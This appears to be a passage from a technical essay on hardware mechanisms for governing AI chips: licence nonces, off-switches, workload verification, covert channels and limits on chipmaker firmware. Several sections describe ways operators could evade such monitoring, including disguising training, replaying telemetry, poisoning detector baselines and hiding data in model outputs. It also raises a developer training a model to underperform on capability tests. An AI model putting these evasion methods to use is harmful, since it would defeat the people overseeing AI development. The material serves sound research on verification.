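- They depend on an external high-voltage supply to write the antifuses, and Petrie warns that an attacker may be able to disable it. If the count failed to advance, the owner could reuse a licence.
- They can accept only a limited number of licences. Petrie considers 2,000 antifuse bits enough for daily licences over five years. Those licences would use about 1,825 bits and leave 175 for restarts, or 35 a year. A block that ran out could never accept another licence.
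- Someone with brief access to the policy key could sign licences for years of future nonces. With random nonces this is impossible, because nobody knows the next nonce until the block generates it.

Petrie presents the counter-based blocks as a supplement to the random ones, to protect against a faulty or rigged generator. A chip with both types would still have a covert channel, though a smaller one. A buyer worried about leaks would want every block to use a counter, or would need some other way to check the random nonces.

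Research on a related problem suggests such a method. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) consider how inspectors could stop a data centre's operator from smuggling out the results of secret AI work. They list nonces, precise timestamps and chip temperatures among the data that an inspector cannot verify, and propose rules to limit how much of it may leave. They note that replacing random values in network messages with fixed, predictable ones would close the covert channel but would also help attackers hijack connections. They therefore propose a coin-flip protocol, in which two parties who distrust each other generate a random number together.

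A version for licences might work as follows. The block picks a random number *a* and gives the owner a hash of it, which commits the block to *a* without revealing it. The owner then picks a random number *b* and sends it to the block. The block reveals *a*, the owner checks it against the hash, and both combine the two numbers bit by bit to produce the nonce:

nonce = *a* XOR *b*

XOR gives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. The owner cannot force the block to repeat an old nonce, because the owner has to choose *b* before seeing *a*. The block cannot hide readable data in the nonce either, because an outsider who does not know *b* sees only random bits. A block designed to leak data could still leak a little by aborting the exchange after certain results, but the owner would see the failures. Each block would need extra circuitry for this, and its designers would have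 to show that the exchange does not create new ways to forge a licence.

### The same promise in firmware

The embedded off-switch does in hardware what Petrie's 2024 design for offline licensing would do through a firmware update. In that design, each licence contains the chip's identification number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The paper's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly six days on a 2 GHz chip.

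At start-up, the firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence it has not used. It accepts one only if the chip number matches, the licence number is higher than any used before, the allowance is reasonable and the regulator's signature is valid. It then records the licence number, counts down the allowed cycles as the chip works, and halts the chip when none are left.

This version carries less risk of leaks than random nonces in one respect, because the rising licence number prevents a licence from being reused without the chip having to send out a random request. The owner can apply for licences with a list of chip numbers, by email if necessary. But the chip must store the highest licence number where nobody can alter it, and Petrie expected existing chips to have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. For chips with no secure memory to spare, he proposed that the firmware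 generate a random request at each start, which brings back the covert channel.

The regulator's key can only sign allowances in either design, but in the 2024 version that limit depends on the chipmaker's replaceable firmware, so a new release could treat certain licences as instructions to copy memory. Petrie discusses how chip owners could escape the licensing if someone stole the chipmaker's key or an employee slipped a backdoor into a release. Owners also have reason to fear both events, because altered firmware could just as easily be used to spy on them.

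The embedded blocks would ensure that licences could never be used to read the owner's data. The chipmaker's firmware would still be on the chip, though, and might be able to read the data by other routes.

### A commercial precedent

Signed messages have already controlled what a processor will do after sale. Ansari reports that a RAND study noted that offline licensing resembles Intel On Demand, a service that unlocked extra features in server processors. Intel offered it on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips, and customers could activate features permanently or pay based on use. The features were already built into the chip, and most were accelerators for particular tasks, such as moving data.

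According to the Linux kernel (2022) documentation, a customer first loads a certificate containing a key, and then a signed file that names the feature to activate. The processor's On Demand hardware uses the key to check the file and updates the configuration, and the feature becomes fully active after a complete restart. Box's *Intel Software Defined Silicon* describes a Linux driver that only forwards the request to the hardware, so the operating system does not decide whether the feature is activated.

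The interface is narrow, much as a policy key's should be. Intel (2022) lists five commands, which load the key certificate, load a licence, read a report on the installed licences, read a report on the use of metered features, and perform attestation. None of them reads the customer's memory. Each licence is tied to a single processor by its serial number, so a customer cannot copy it to others, and the processor counts failed attempts in each power cycle against a set threshold. The usage report gives the running time of each metered feature, so here too the licensing system reveals something about the customer's work.

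On Demand is nonetheless weaker evidence for a hardware-fixed limit than it may seem. The key that checks licences is in rewritable memory, whereas Petrie would put it in the circuit layout. Intel's documentation also describes firmware that handles the messages and skips certain reserved fields in each licence, even though the signature covers them. A later version could presumably use those fields. On Demand does show that a large chipmaker could build signed, per-chip licensing into a commercial processor.

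The product does not seem to have lasted. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Critics had objected to paying again for circuits already inside processors they had bought. Without a licence, an Intel processor lacked only optional features, whereas an AI accelerator with embedded off-switches would not work at all.

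### The power to withhold

The holder of the policy key can still switch the chip off by declining to sign a new licence, however tightly the circuit limits the key. The length of a licence determines how quickly the shutdown takes effect. If licences last half a day, the oversight body can halt a data centre within hours. Longer licences give the owner more time to object or find another remedy, but they also slow the response to a real emergency. The RAND study describes a gentler alternative, in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. That might let an owner save its work, but it would be of little use for training a model.

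An accident could have the same effect as a refusal. If every copy of the policy key were destroyed, the chips would stop permanently, because their circuits would accept no other key. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries to prevent this.

Sharing the policy key among several governments may help, depending on how many must sign. If a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 governments can block it by refusing to sign. With five governments and a rule of three signatures, three must refuse before the chips stop. Ansari suggests that requiring approval from all or a majority of a group of governments could reduce any single party's control over the off-switch. A majority rule would do this, but if all five had to sign, any one of them could stop the chips alone. If one signature were enough, the chips would stop only if all five refused, but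 a thief with any one of the five keys could unlock every chip.

Power failures give the oversight body further leverage, because every allowance returns to 0 when the chip loses power. The owner loses any unused computing time and must obtain new licences for every block before work can resume. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that chips can keep running if the connection to the oversight body fails, but this works only while the power stays on. After a blackout that also cut communications, a data centre would be unable to restart, even if it had weeks of allowance left beforehand.

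The loss is difficult to avoid because, to keep an allowance through a shutdown, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but an attacker cannot. Otherwise, the owner could save a copy of a full allowance and restore it each time the allowance ran out. For this reason, Petrie accepted the same loss in his 2024 firmware design.

Counter-based nonces offer a partial solution. Since the next few nonces are known in advance, the oversight body could sign some spare licences and let the owner keep them in a safe for use after a power failure. Petrie's 2024 paper treats hoarding licences as an attack, because an owner with a large stock could keep working after the regulator had stopped issuing licences, but an owner would regard the same stock as insurance. The two sides could agree on its size, for example enough to run every chip for 30 days, though the oversight body then couldn't stop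 the chips any sooner. Without such a reserve, the oversight body could attach almost any condition to the next licence, including that the owner first install new firmware.

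## Rules about workloads and the access to data they need

The off-switch can limit computing time without any information about the owner's workload. Other rules concern the workload itself, such as a ceiling on the size of a training run, a ban on certain kinds of model, or a duty to pass safety tests. No mechanism can check these rules without some information about the workload. Petrie and Aarne's 25 design goals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees include access to the accelerator's workload data (goal 2) and the absence of backdoors for secret surveillance or control (goal 11). To meet both goals, a designer has to let the mechanism read workload data and prevent it from ever passing that data on.

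### What each rule requires the mechanism to see

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checks on AI work into three groups. Compute accounting measures how much computation took place. Workload classification identifies the type of work, such as training a model or running a finished one (inference). Detailed workload verification covers specifics such as the contents of the training data. The table ranks rules more finely, starting with those that need the least data.

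| What the mechanism must see | A rule it could check | What a leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time used | Limit on hours of operation | When and how much the owner computes |
| Which chips are linked | Limit on cluster size | The layout of the data centre |
| Network traffic | Ban on joining clusters for training | The type of work and, from message contents, parts of the model |
| Operation counts | Limit on the size of a training run | The scale of each project |
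| Code | Ban on certain algorithms | Research methods |
| Memory contents | Rules on model design, training data or safety tests | Weights, training data and users' queries |

The order is approximate. An operation count reveals less than the contents of a network message, but it ranks higher here because a mechanism that totals the operations behind one model must also follow data from chip to chip.

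A regulator can sometimes replace a rule that needs a lot of data with a cruder one that needs less. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's text responses but not the gradients, the large sets of numerical corrections that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not to the code. However, O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised a few devices could use them to carry averaged gradients between groups, and that training methods that need less bandwidth are improving.

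Rules about algorithms are harder to replace in this way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a check that every AI algorithm on the monitored chips is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Software could review the code so that no outsider would have to read it.

Safety tests require the most access, because the mechanism has to run the model or confirm that someone else ran the right one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could refuse to continue training once a model exceeds a set score on a test of dangerous capabilities. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues think this would be very difficult to rule out while keeping the training private.

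### Watching from outside the chip

Several projects in 2026 examined how much a verifier can learn without seeing code or data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used physical measurements that Nvidia GPUs always make available, without slowing the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, report that this method averaged 98% accuracy across twenty ways of disguising training but caught only 43% of the hardest, which mixed small training updates into ordinary inference. They also note that software under the operator's control reads these measurements, so a dishonest operator could replay readings from a permitted job.

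Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models new to it. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected 48–88% of training under the hardest disguise. Adding a rule that checked for the brief drop in power when training updates the weights raised this to at least 98%.

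Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but needed no examples of forbidden work. The detector learned the supply-current patterns of permitted work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson used one H200 and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The operator could also corrupt the reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero, with no false alarms to warn the verifier.

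An external probe gives neither signing key any new power, which should appeal to a buyer. However, it requires physical access to the hardware and can only support rules about broad types of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers measuring from even further away, with a single meter that covers one large training run and many smaller jobs together. Neither kind of measurement could show that a developer had left weapons research out of the training data.

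Physical signals can also reveal secrets, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used them to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Their own classifier worked almost as well after they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, so a buyer could ask for a probe that physically filters out the finer detail. A spy would then get less information, but the remaining signal might still reveal secrets.

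### A guarantee processor on the data path

The mechanism has to be close to the data to check the more detailed rules. In Petrie and Aarne's "interlock" design, the guarantee processor inside the chip's casing controls the only route for data and instructions entering the chip. It can therefore inspect or stop traffic without relying on the chip's own reports, which is useful if the parties do not trust the chipmaker.

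The processor's position determines which data it can read and how fast it must work. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB of data per second with its memory, 900 GB with nearby chips and 128 GB with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power, respectively. They consider the network interface controller, which connects servers to each other, a promising place for the processor because other manufacturers can replace the controller. A processor there would miss traffic that stays inside a server unless it also read the accelerator's memory directly, which such controllers can do.

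The traffic alone does not reveal what the chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the data it uses. The guarantee processor would then repeat a random sample of the operations and compare the results. They would like it to be powerful enough to check the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. To repeat a multiplication, the processor needs the actual numbers, which may be model weights or part of a user's query, so it needs far more access than a meter does.

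### Counting operations across many chips

A limit on the size of a training run is difficult to check one chip at a time. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference when all of it is working on one large training run. A developer could also present a long run as several unrelated short ones. To prevent this, they would count every operation that could have influenced a piece of data, whichever chip performed it:

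1. Each accelerator restarts, which clears its memory.
2. Its guarantee processor creates a new session identifier and sets the count for that session to 0. The count then rises as the accelerator works.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the guarantee processor attaches its log, which lists every session that has contributed and the latest count it has for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

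If *L(s)* is the receiver's count for session *s*, and *M(s)* is the count that arrives with the message, the update and the total are:

*L(s)* ← max(*L(s)*, *M(s)*)

total = sum of *L(s)* over all sessions

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's log contains 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

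Each entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count, so a log of a million sources takes about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. Sending the log at 900 GB per second would take about 33 microseconds, but it would add a heavy load to frequent short messages. They suggest that some chips could summarise the counts of whole groups.

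A developer could evade a limit on operations per run by saving a partly trained model and bringing it back into the cluster later as "new" data. The guarantee processor would therefore log a hash of all data entering the cluster. An auditor could then confirm where the data came from, or the system could impose a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations by running one job after another would take at least 30 months. An audit is faster but may involve inspecting samples of the training data, so even a limit on operations can require an outsider to see some of the owner's data.

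The finished count can also reveal more than the rule requires. Petrie and colleagues want an owner to be able to prove that training used fewer than a certain number of operations without disclosing the exact figure. But in the counting scheme, the certificate attached to exported data can include the whole log, so that later calculations do not count the same work twice. Anyone who received that log would learn how many chips took part and how much work each one did. The owner could avoid this by keeping the log for later runs and giving the oversight body only the result of comparing the count with the limit.

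### A promise to read but not reveal

Unlike the off-switch, a guarantee processor has to read the owner's data, so its buyer must accept the weaker promise that the mechanism will not reveal what it reads. Petrie and Aarne would have the processor check the rule locally and sign a certificate that the work complied, which the owner could choose to show to others. That choice may mean little, because they also suggest that new operating licences could depend on auditors having received evidence of compliance. An owner who withheld the certificate would then lose the use of the chips.

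The promise is also hard to keep if the processor wrongly reports a violation, because the owner may have to disclose the workload to show that it complied. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the owner could instead reproduce the error with a different, harmless workload. This might work for a simple fault in the checking software, but probably not for one that appears only in a very large training run.

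Computer scientists have a strict definition of a system that reveals nothing, called non-interference. Let *d* be the owner's data, *m* the messages that the oversight body sends, and out(*d*, *m*) everything that the oversight body can observe in return, including when it arrives. The system satisfies non-interference if, for all messages *m* and any two sets of data *d₁* and *d₂*:

out(*d₁*, *m*) = out(*d₂*, *m*)

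Under this standard, replacing the owner's data with any other data would make no difference that the oversight body could see. A limit on hours can come close to this, but a limit on training size can't meet the standard because a run that breaks the rule has to produce a different verdict from one that complies. At most, a designer can make any two workloads with the same verdict look identical from outside.

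### How much a verdict can leak

A sequence of *n* yes-or-no verdicts has 2ⁿ possible values, so it can carry at most *n* bits of information. An honest mechanism normally reveals much less. If one verdict in a thousand is a failure, each verdict carries about 0.01 bits on average. A dishonest guarantee processor could leak all *n* bits by using each verdict to send one bit of a secret, but about half the verdicts would then be failures, and an owner who knew the workloads complied would notice.

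Varying the time at which a verdict appears would be less conspicuous. If an observer can distinguish *T* possible times for each verdict, the limit becomes:

maximum leak = *n* × log₂(2*T*) bits

A daily verdict that may appear at any second of the day can carry about 17 bits instead of one, because its timing can also encode information. The table shows how long a leak would take at one verdict per chip per day.

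| Hidden data | Verdict at a fixed time | Verdict at any second of the day |
|---|---|---|
| A 32-byte key from one chip | 256 days | 15 days |
| A 1 TB model from 100,000 chips | About 219,000 years | About 12,600 years |

Verdicts leak data much too slowly for anyone to steal a large model through them, but the off-switch's random nonces are fast enough. Verdicts can still leak a key, and 256 chips that held the same key could leak it in one day. A single daily verdict for the whole data centre would be safer than one for each chip.

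Cankaya and colleagues show that timing leaks can be much worse on a busy connection. In their design for monitoring a data centre's traffic, a sender who varies the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window could convey up to 19 bits per window, or roughly 20 MB a day. They propose fixing the number of packets for each connection in each window, which removes most of the sender's freedom to signal this way. The same calculation applies to a mechanism that spies on the operator and sends out data by varying packet counts.

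To protect the owner, the chip would also have to limit which questions the oversight body may ask and how often it may ask them. Suppose the body may ask whether a training run used fewer than *X* operations and may change *X* each time. It could find the size of the run to within a thousandth of the original range in ten questions by halving the remaining range with each one. The holder of a policy key that could install any rule might ask for the bits of an encryption key one by one.

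### What the silicon could fix

A designer could enforce these limits in a small output circuit instead of in the guarantee processor's software. The processor would send this circuit one bit, meaning pass or fail. The circuit would add the rule number and the date, sign the certificate with a key that the processor cannot reach, and release it at a fixed time. The signature method should allow only one valid signature for each message, so that the choice of signature cannot carry hidden data. The owner would receive the certificate in readable form and decide whether to forward it. Even if the processor ran malicious code, it could put only one bit into each certificate.

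This would work only if the processor had no other way to send data out, but an interlock handles the owner's ordinary traffic, which could carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that small variations in a model's responses could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word), even when inspectors rerun the model to check them. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could leak a 1 TB model in less than three days. An interlock that could alter responses might use the same method. Petrie and Aarne mention a simpler version that only reads a copy of the traffic from a buffer and leaves encryption to other hardware. This version could still enforce a rule if it had a separate wire to stop the chip. But it would have less control over which chips can exchange data, because it would not manage the encryption keys as the fuller design does.

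Petrie and Aarne specify that checks run locally, and they want the guarantee processor's cryptography to reveal nothing through its timing or power use. They leave the form of disclosure to whoever adopts the system. Auditors might receive full logs immediately, after a delay, or only after an incident. In one option, each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority before it connects to other chips, and these requests reveal the cluster's layout. The processor runs general-purpose code that authorised signers can update, so a promise about what leaves the chip depends on that code unless a separate circuit enforces the promise.

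Cankaya and colleagues describe the outward path in more detail, although their design covers a whole data centre rather than a single chip. Only hashes of the traffic reach the verifier, over a dedicated optical fibre. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on that fibre, and a device the operator controls resets the timing. The operator can therefore confirm that nothing else gets out, without trusting the processor that computes the hashes.

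The verifier cannot tell from the hashes alone whether the work complied, so it picks some at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. The verifier never sees the data directly, but the data's privacy depends on the facility's security.

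## Limiting what firmware signed by the chipmaker can reach

Fixed circuits can keep licences and verdicts from carrying the owner's data, but they do not stop the chipmaker's firmware from reaching that data in another way. The vendor key is harder to limit than the policy key because it approves whole programs, and no list of permitted values covers everything a program might do.

Nvidia's GPUs show how much code a vendor key may have to approve. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* describes an on-chip controller, the GPU System Processor (GSP), that can take over start-up and management tasks from the driver, the software that operates the GPU from the owner's main processor. Nvidia contributed 62 MB of GSP firmware files to Linux, covering several generations of GPU, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025)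 decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GSP in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

### How far Nvidia's signed code reaches

Nvidia engineers have described part of this system in the Linux kernel documentation. Their page, *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, lists three privilege levels for code on the GPU's small controllers. Code at the highest level "has access to pretty much everything on the chip", and the controller's boot ROM checks the code's signature before running it. Code at the two lower levels has fewer privileges, and top-level code normally has to load it.

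On Ampere, the generation before the H100, the main GSP firmware runs one privilege level below the top. A small top-level program on another controller checks and starts it. This is a sensible use of least privilege because a mistake in the largest body of code does less damage, but it does not limit a company that signs the code at both levels. The GSP also runs top-level code at times, such as during start-up, before it returns to its ordinary firmware.

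On the H100, a dedicated security processor boots from ROM and checks a loader, which then checks and starts the GSP firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that the company writes and signs all the firmware on the GPU.

Nvidia has not published a full account of what the GSP firmware can reach on the H100, but Gu and colleagues found good evidence that it can reach protected memory. In the chip's confidential mode, the driver cannot read or write this memory directly, so it sends the GSP requests to move the data. They recorded 4,394 such transfers over the life of one virtual machine, including 453 reads. For each read, the GSP encrypts data from the GPU's memory and copies it to a buffer outside that memory. Firmware that can do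 this at the driver's request could presumably also do it without a request.

### Why no circuit can certify firmware

Secure boot would protect an owner much more if the chip could also test new firmware for hidden functions. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general test. If some programs have a given behavior and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behavior.

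The reasoning is short. Suppose a circuit could always tell whether a program will ever send the owner's data out of the chip. Take any program *q*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *q* in simulation and discard its output.
2. Send the owner's data out.

The new program leaks data only if *q* eventually finishes. The circuit could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always do that.

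The theorem assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real controller has a fixed amount, so a tester could in principle follow the firmware through every state the controller can enter. But a controller with 1 MB of memory has 2⁸³⁸⁸⁶⁰⁸ possible states, a number with about 2.5 million digits, so this is impractical.

Engineers can still prove that one particular program is safe. A chipmaker could supply a proof with each update, and code in ROM could check it, which is much easier than finding one. That might work for a few thousand lines of code but would be very difficult for tens of megabytes. Someone would also have to define "hidden function" precisely, which is hard because a deliberate flaw that lets an outsider take control can look exactly like an ordinary programming mistake.

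The chip could instead accept updates in a language too limited to hide much. Nvidia already uses something close to this for part of the start-up process. In a set of changes to the Linux driver, Courbot (2025) describes a script that reads and writes registers, the small storage cells through which code controls a circuit. The script sets the memory timings, power sequence, clocks and cooling after each reset. If such a script had no loops and could write only to listed registers, a fixed circuit could check it line by line. The chipmaker could then correct many settings without installing new code.

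Some repairs will still need real programs. The hardware can only limit what that code can reach, whatever the code does.

### Separate controllers and access masks

An access mask is a set of bits that determines which privilege levels may read or write a register. Courbot gives the example of a status register that the host computer cannot read at first. The driver can check whether the GPU is ready only after top-level firmware changes the mask during start-up.

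This mask restricts the host but not the signer, because signed firmware sets it. To confine the vendor key, a designer would have to wire the masks of sensitive registers into the circuit and provide no privilege level that overrides them. The designer could then give each controller access to only the registers it needs. A controller for clocks and cooling, for example, needs temperature sensors and clock settings but not the owner's memory.

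If the chipmaker signed malicious firmware for that controller, the firmware could not read model weights. It could still stop the chip or cause errors by setting the voltage too low. It might also send signals to someone outside by varying the chip's power draw, but it would have no secrets to send unless another part of the chip supplied them.

Masks are easy to defeat if the designer considers only direct connections. Many chips have copying circuits that move data from one address to another. Firmware that cannot read memory itself might write the address of the owner's data into a copying circuit's register and have the data delivered. The inspector therefore has to work out the controller's full reach in stages:

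reach₀ = everything the controller can read or write directly

reachₙ₊₁ = reachₙ plus everything that circuits controlled through reachₙ can read or write

The inspector repeats the second step until it adds nothing to the set. If the owner's memory is not in the final set, no program on that controller can read it through the chip's ordinary logic. For the vendor key, the inspector must combine the sets for every controller whose firmware that key can sign, since programs on different controllers could pass data to each other.

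### Memory firewalls

A memory firewall checks the address of each request and blocks those outside a permitted range. For a controller with one permitted window, the rule could be as simple as:

allow(*address*) = *base* ≤ *address* < *limit*

On an H100 with 80 GB of memory, a designer might give a controller a 1 GB window for its own work and block it from the other 79 GB.

Each of Nvidia's controllers has a small copying engine that can move data between the controller and either the GPU's memory or the host's. The Linux kernel documentation describes a protection unit that controls which external memory this engine may access, but does not specify who sets the unit's rules or whether anything locks them. If the controller's own firmware can change the rules, they offer no protection against whoever signs that firmware.

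Nvidia also uses firewalls to protect its firmware from everyone else. During start-up, top-level code reserves a region of the GPU's memory for power-management data, which, according to Courbot, only top-level code can access. An owner who distrusts the chipmaker would instead want a firewall that keeps the firmware from reaching the owner's data. The circuits could be similar, but code in mask ROM would have to set and lock the boundaries before any replaceable firmware ran.

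Firmware could still reach the owner's data despite a locked boundary. If firmware is allowed to replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, it controls which physical cells an address refers to, and could make the owner's data appear inside its own window. To prevent this, the firewall would have to check the physical location after any such replacement. Also, if a later start-up gives the controller a different window, that window may still contain the owner's files unless the chip erases it first.

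### Manifests that declare a firmware's rights

Different firmware images need different access, and a designer may not want to fix every boundary years in advance. The chipmaker could instead give each image a manifest, a signed list of the registers and memory ranges that its code may use. Code in ROM would read the manifest, set the masks and firewalls to match, lock them, and then start the firmware.

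A manifest can contain the damage from a bug, since an attacker who takes over the running code gets only the access on the list. It does not limit the chipmaker, who could sign a new manifest that asks for more. The signed header in Caliptra that names the more privileged component has the same weakness. For a hardware-fixed limit, the chip must also store a ceiling, which is the most that any image for that controller may have:

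granted = requested AND ceiling

With the ceiling wired into the chip, a request for the owner's memory would fail even with a valid signature. The manifest could lower the firmware's rights below the ceiling but not raise them above it.

Even without a ceiling, manifests can help an owner spot suspicious updates. An owner may be unable to understand a large firmware image but can easily notice that the manifest for an update described as a cooling fix lists network access. The owner could reject such updates automatically, although a manifest that lists nothing unusual proves only that the code will stay within the listed access.

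### Keys that firmware can use but not read

A chip can also keep the owner's data encrypted wherever firmware might reach it, and deliver the decryption key directly to the circuits that need it. The OpenTitan keys that hardware passes to other circuits work this way. Gu and colleagues report that only one controller on the H100, the Secure Processor, can access the private identity key in the chip's fuses. But that controller also runs firmware, so this restriction protects the key from the rest of the chip and not necessarily from firmware signed by Nvidia.

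The H100 uses the same fused secret to create the key that signs its attestation reports. It mixes the secret with a measurement of the firmware, so changed firmware produces a different signing key:

key = *f*(device secret, *H*(firmware))

A chip could protect stored data in this way too. New firmware would derive a new key, so it could not decrypt anything the chip had stored under the old one. This would not protect data that the owner loaded after the update.

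Encryption cannot protect the data during computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that running a model requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are not yet practical for large AI models. The chip therefore has to hold readable data somewhere, and firewalls must keep firmware away from it.

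Encryption is more useful where data leaves protected memory. In confidential mode, the H100's copy engines encrypt data whenever it leaves. If the owner's computer alone had the matching key, malicious firmware could order a copy, but outsiders couldn't read it. The designer would have to encrypt data on every route out, including the fast links to other GPUs.

The H100 does not seem to go that far. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GSP negotiate a master secret and derive all 44 session keys from it, including 32 for the copying engines. If the GSP firmware can read that secret, it could pass the secret to someone recording the encrypted traffic. A governed AI chip could avoid this by having a fixed circuit negotiate the secret and load the keys directly into the engines. Firmware could then start or end a session without learning any key.

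### Whom confidential computing keeps out

These protections are part of confidential computing, which isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It also produces an attestation that lets the user check which code is running. It is the most developed attempt to protect data on an AI chip, and a buyer might reasonably assume that it protects the data from everyone.

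Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties who want protection from one another: the owner of the model, the person whose data goes into it, and the company that provides the computers. They do not list the chipmaker. The service provider must guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust, the part of the chip on which every later check depends.

| Possible threat | Response of the H100's confidential mode |
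|---|---|
| Host software and its administrators | Blocks protected memory and most registers |
| Someone tapping the link between CPU and GPU | Encrypts the data, though some details of commands remain readable |
| A technician using remote-management or debug ports | Closes the paths that lead to the user's data |
| An attacker who opens the chip package | None, because Nvidia treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope |
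| The signer of the GPU's firmware | None once the signature and version checks pass |

The barrier against the host appears strong. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 16 MB of the H100's main register space from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a nonzero value. With it on, 0.02% did, or 1,042 locations. They could not tell what those locations do, and asked Nvidia to explain why they remain readable.

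An owner cannot run the same test from the GSP's side, because the test program would need Nvidia's signature. The owner cannot easily read the firmware either. According to Nertney, Nvidia began encrypting its firmware, starting with the T4 chip, so that attackers could not search it for security holes. Encryption also makes it harder for an honest outsider to look for hidden functions. Petrie and Aarne likewise expect firmware on a proprietary chip to be harder for auditors to verify than a dedicated guarantee processor.

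Users who rely on attestation must still trust the chipmaker. The H100's attestation report contains up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, which the user's software compares with reference values that Nvidia supplies. If Nvidia published a malicious firmware release along with matching values, the comparison would succeed.

Chipmakers have a practical reason to keep their own firmware inside the trust boundary. Something has to start the chip, set up the firewalls, exchange keys and erase memory before the next user arrives. Nvidia does much of this with firmware, which it can correct after sale.

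Confidential computing may therefore offer less to the foreign buyer of a governed AI chip than to a cloud customer. A company that trains its own model in its own data centre is the model owner, the data owner and the service provider at once. The technology can still protect it from intruders and dishonest staff, but not from the chipmaker's firmware, which the design treats as trusted. Confidential computing could also interfere with an independent guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's current version blocks other companies' devices from directly accessing the GPU's memory.

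### Owner consent on a phone

Another way to limit the vendor key is to require the owner's agreement as well as the vendor's signature. *Insider attack resistance* (Willden, 2018) describes how Google did this on the Pixel 2 to protect users from its own employees. SecurityWeek reported that Google was concerned someone could coerce or trick the few people with access to a signing key. Limiting access to the key made theft less likely but put those people at greater risk.

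The Pixel 2 has a tamper-resistant security chip that stores secrets needed to decrypt the user's data. It releases them only after checking the user's password. Someone with a stolen phone and a properly signed malicious update cannot use the update to skip that check. Without the password, the chip can accept new firmware only by wiping the secrets, which makes the data permanently unreadable. In terms of the signer's powers:

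update and keep secrets = valid signature AND correct password

So the holder of the signing key can destroy the data but not read it. Enigma's *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (2019), a set of conference slides, explains how Google could still improve the program that checks passwords. Google would install a new version beside the old one, and each secret would move to the new one when the user next entered the password.

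The Pixel 3 introduced Titan M, a security chip that runs Google's own firmware. In *Titan M makes Pixel 3 our most secure phone yet*, Google (2018) promises that nobody, including Google itself, can update this firmware unless the user has entered the passcode.

This protects a locked phone in someone else's hands very well, but it does less for an owner who accepts a malicious update thinking it is a routine fix. The owner has then entered the passcode, so the new firmware can use the secrets. If replaceable firmware also enforces the passcode rule, the malicious version could drop that rule for later updates.

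### Owner consent in a data centre

An operator with 100,000 chips cannot type a passcode into each one. The nearest equivalent would be an owner key whose hash is stored in each chip's fuses. The boot ROM would then require the owner's signature as well as the chipmaker's, as Caliptra's does. The owner could keep this key offline between updates and split the authority to sign among several employees.

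Owners of Nvidia GPUs already have some control over firmware updates. According to Gu and colleagues, the GSP firmware normally comes with the driver, which loads it from the host computer when the GPU starts. An owner can therefore decline a new version by keeping the old driver. But an intruder who controls the host could load any signed version that the GPU still accepts. A check in ROM for the owner's signature would prevent this.

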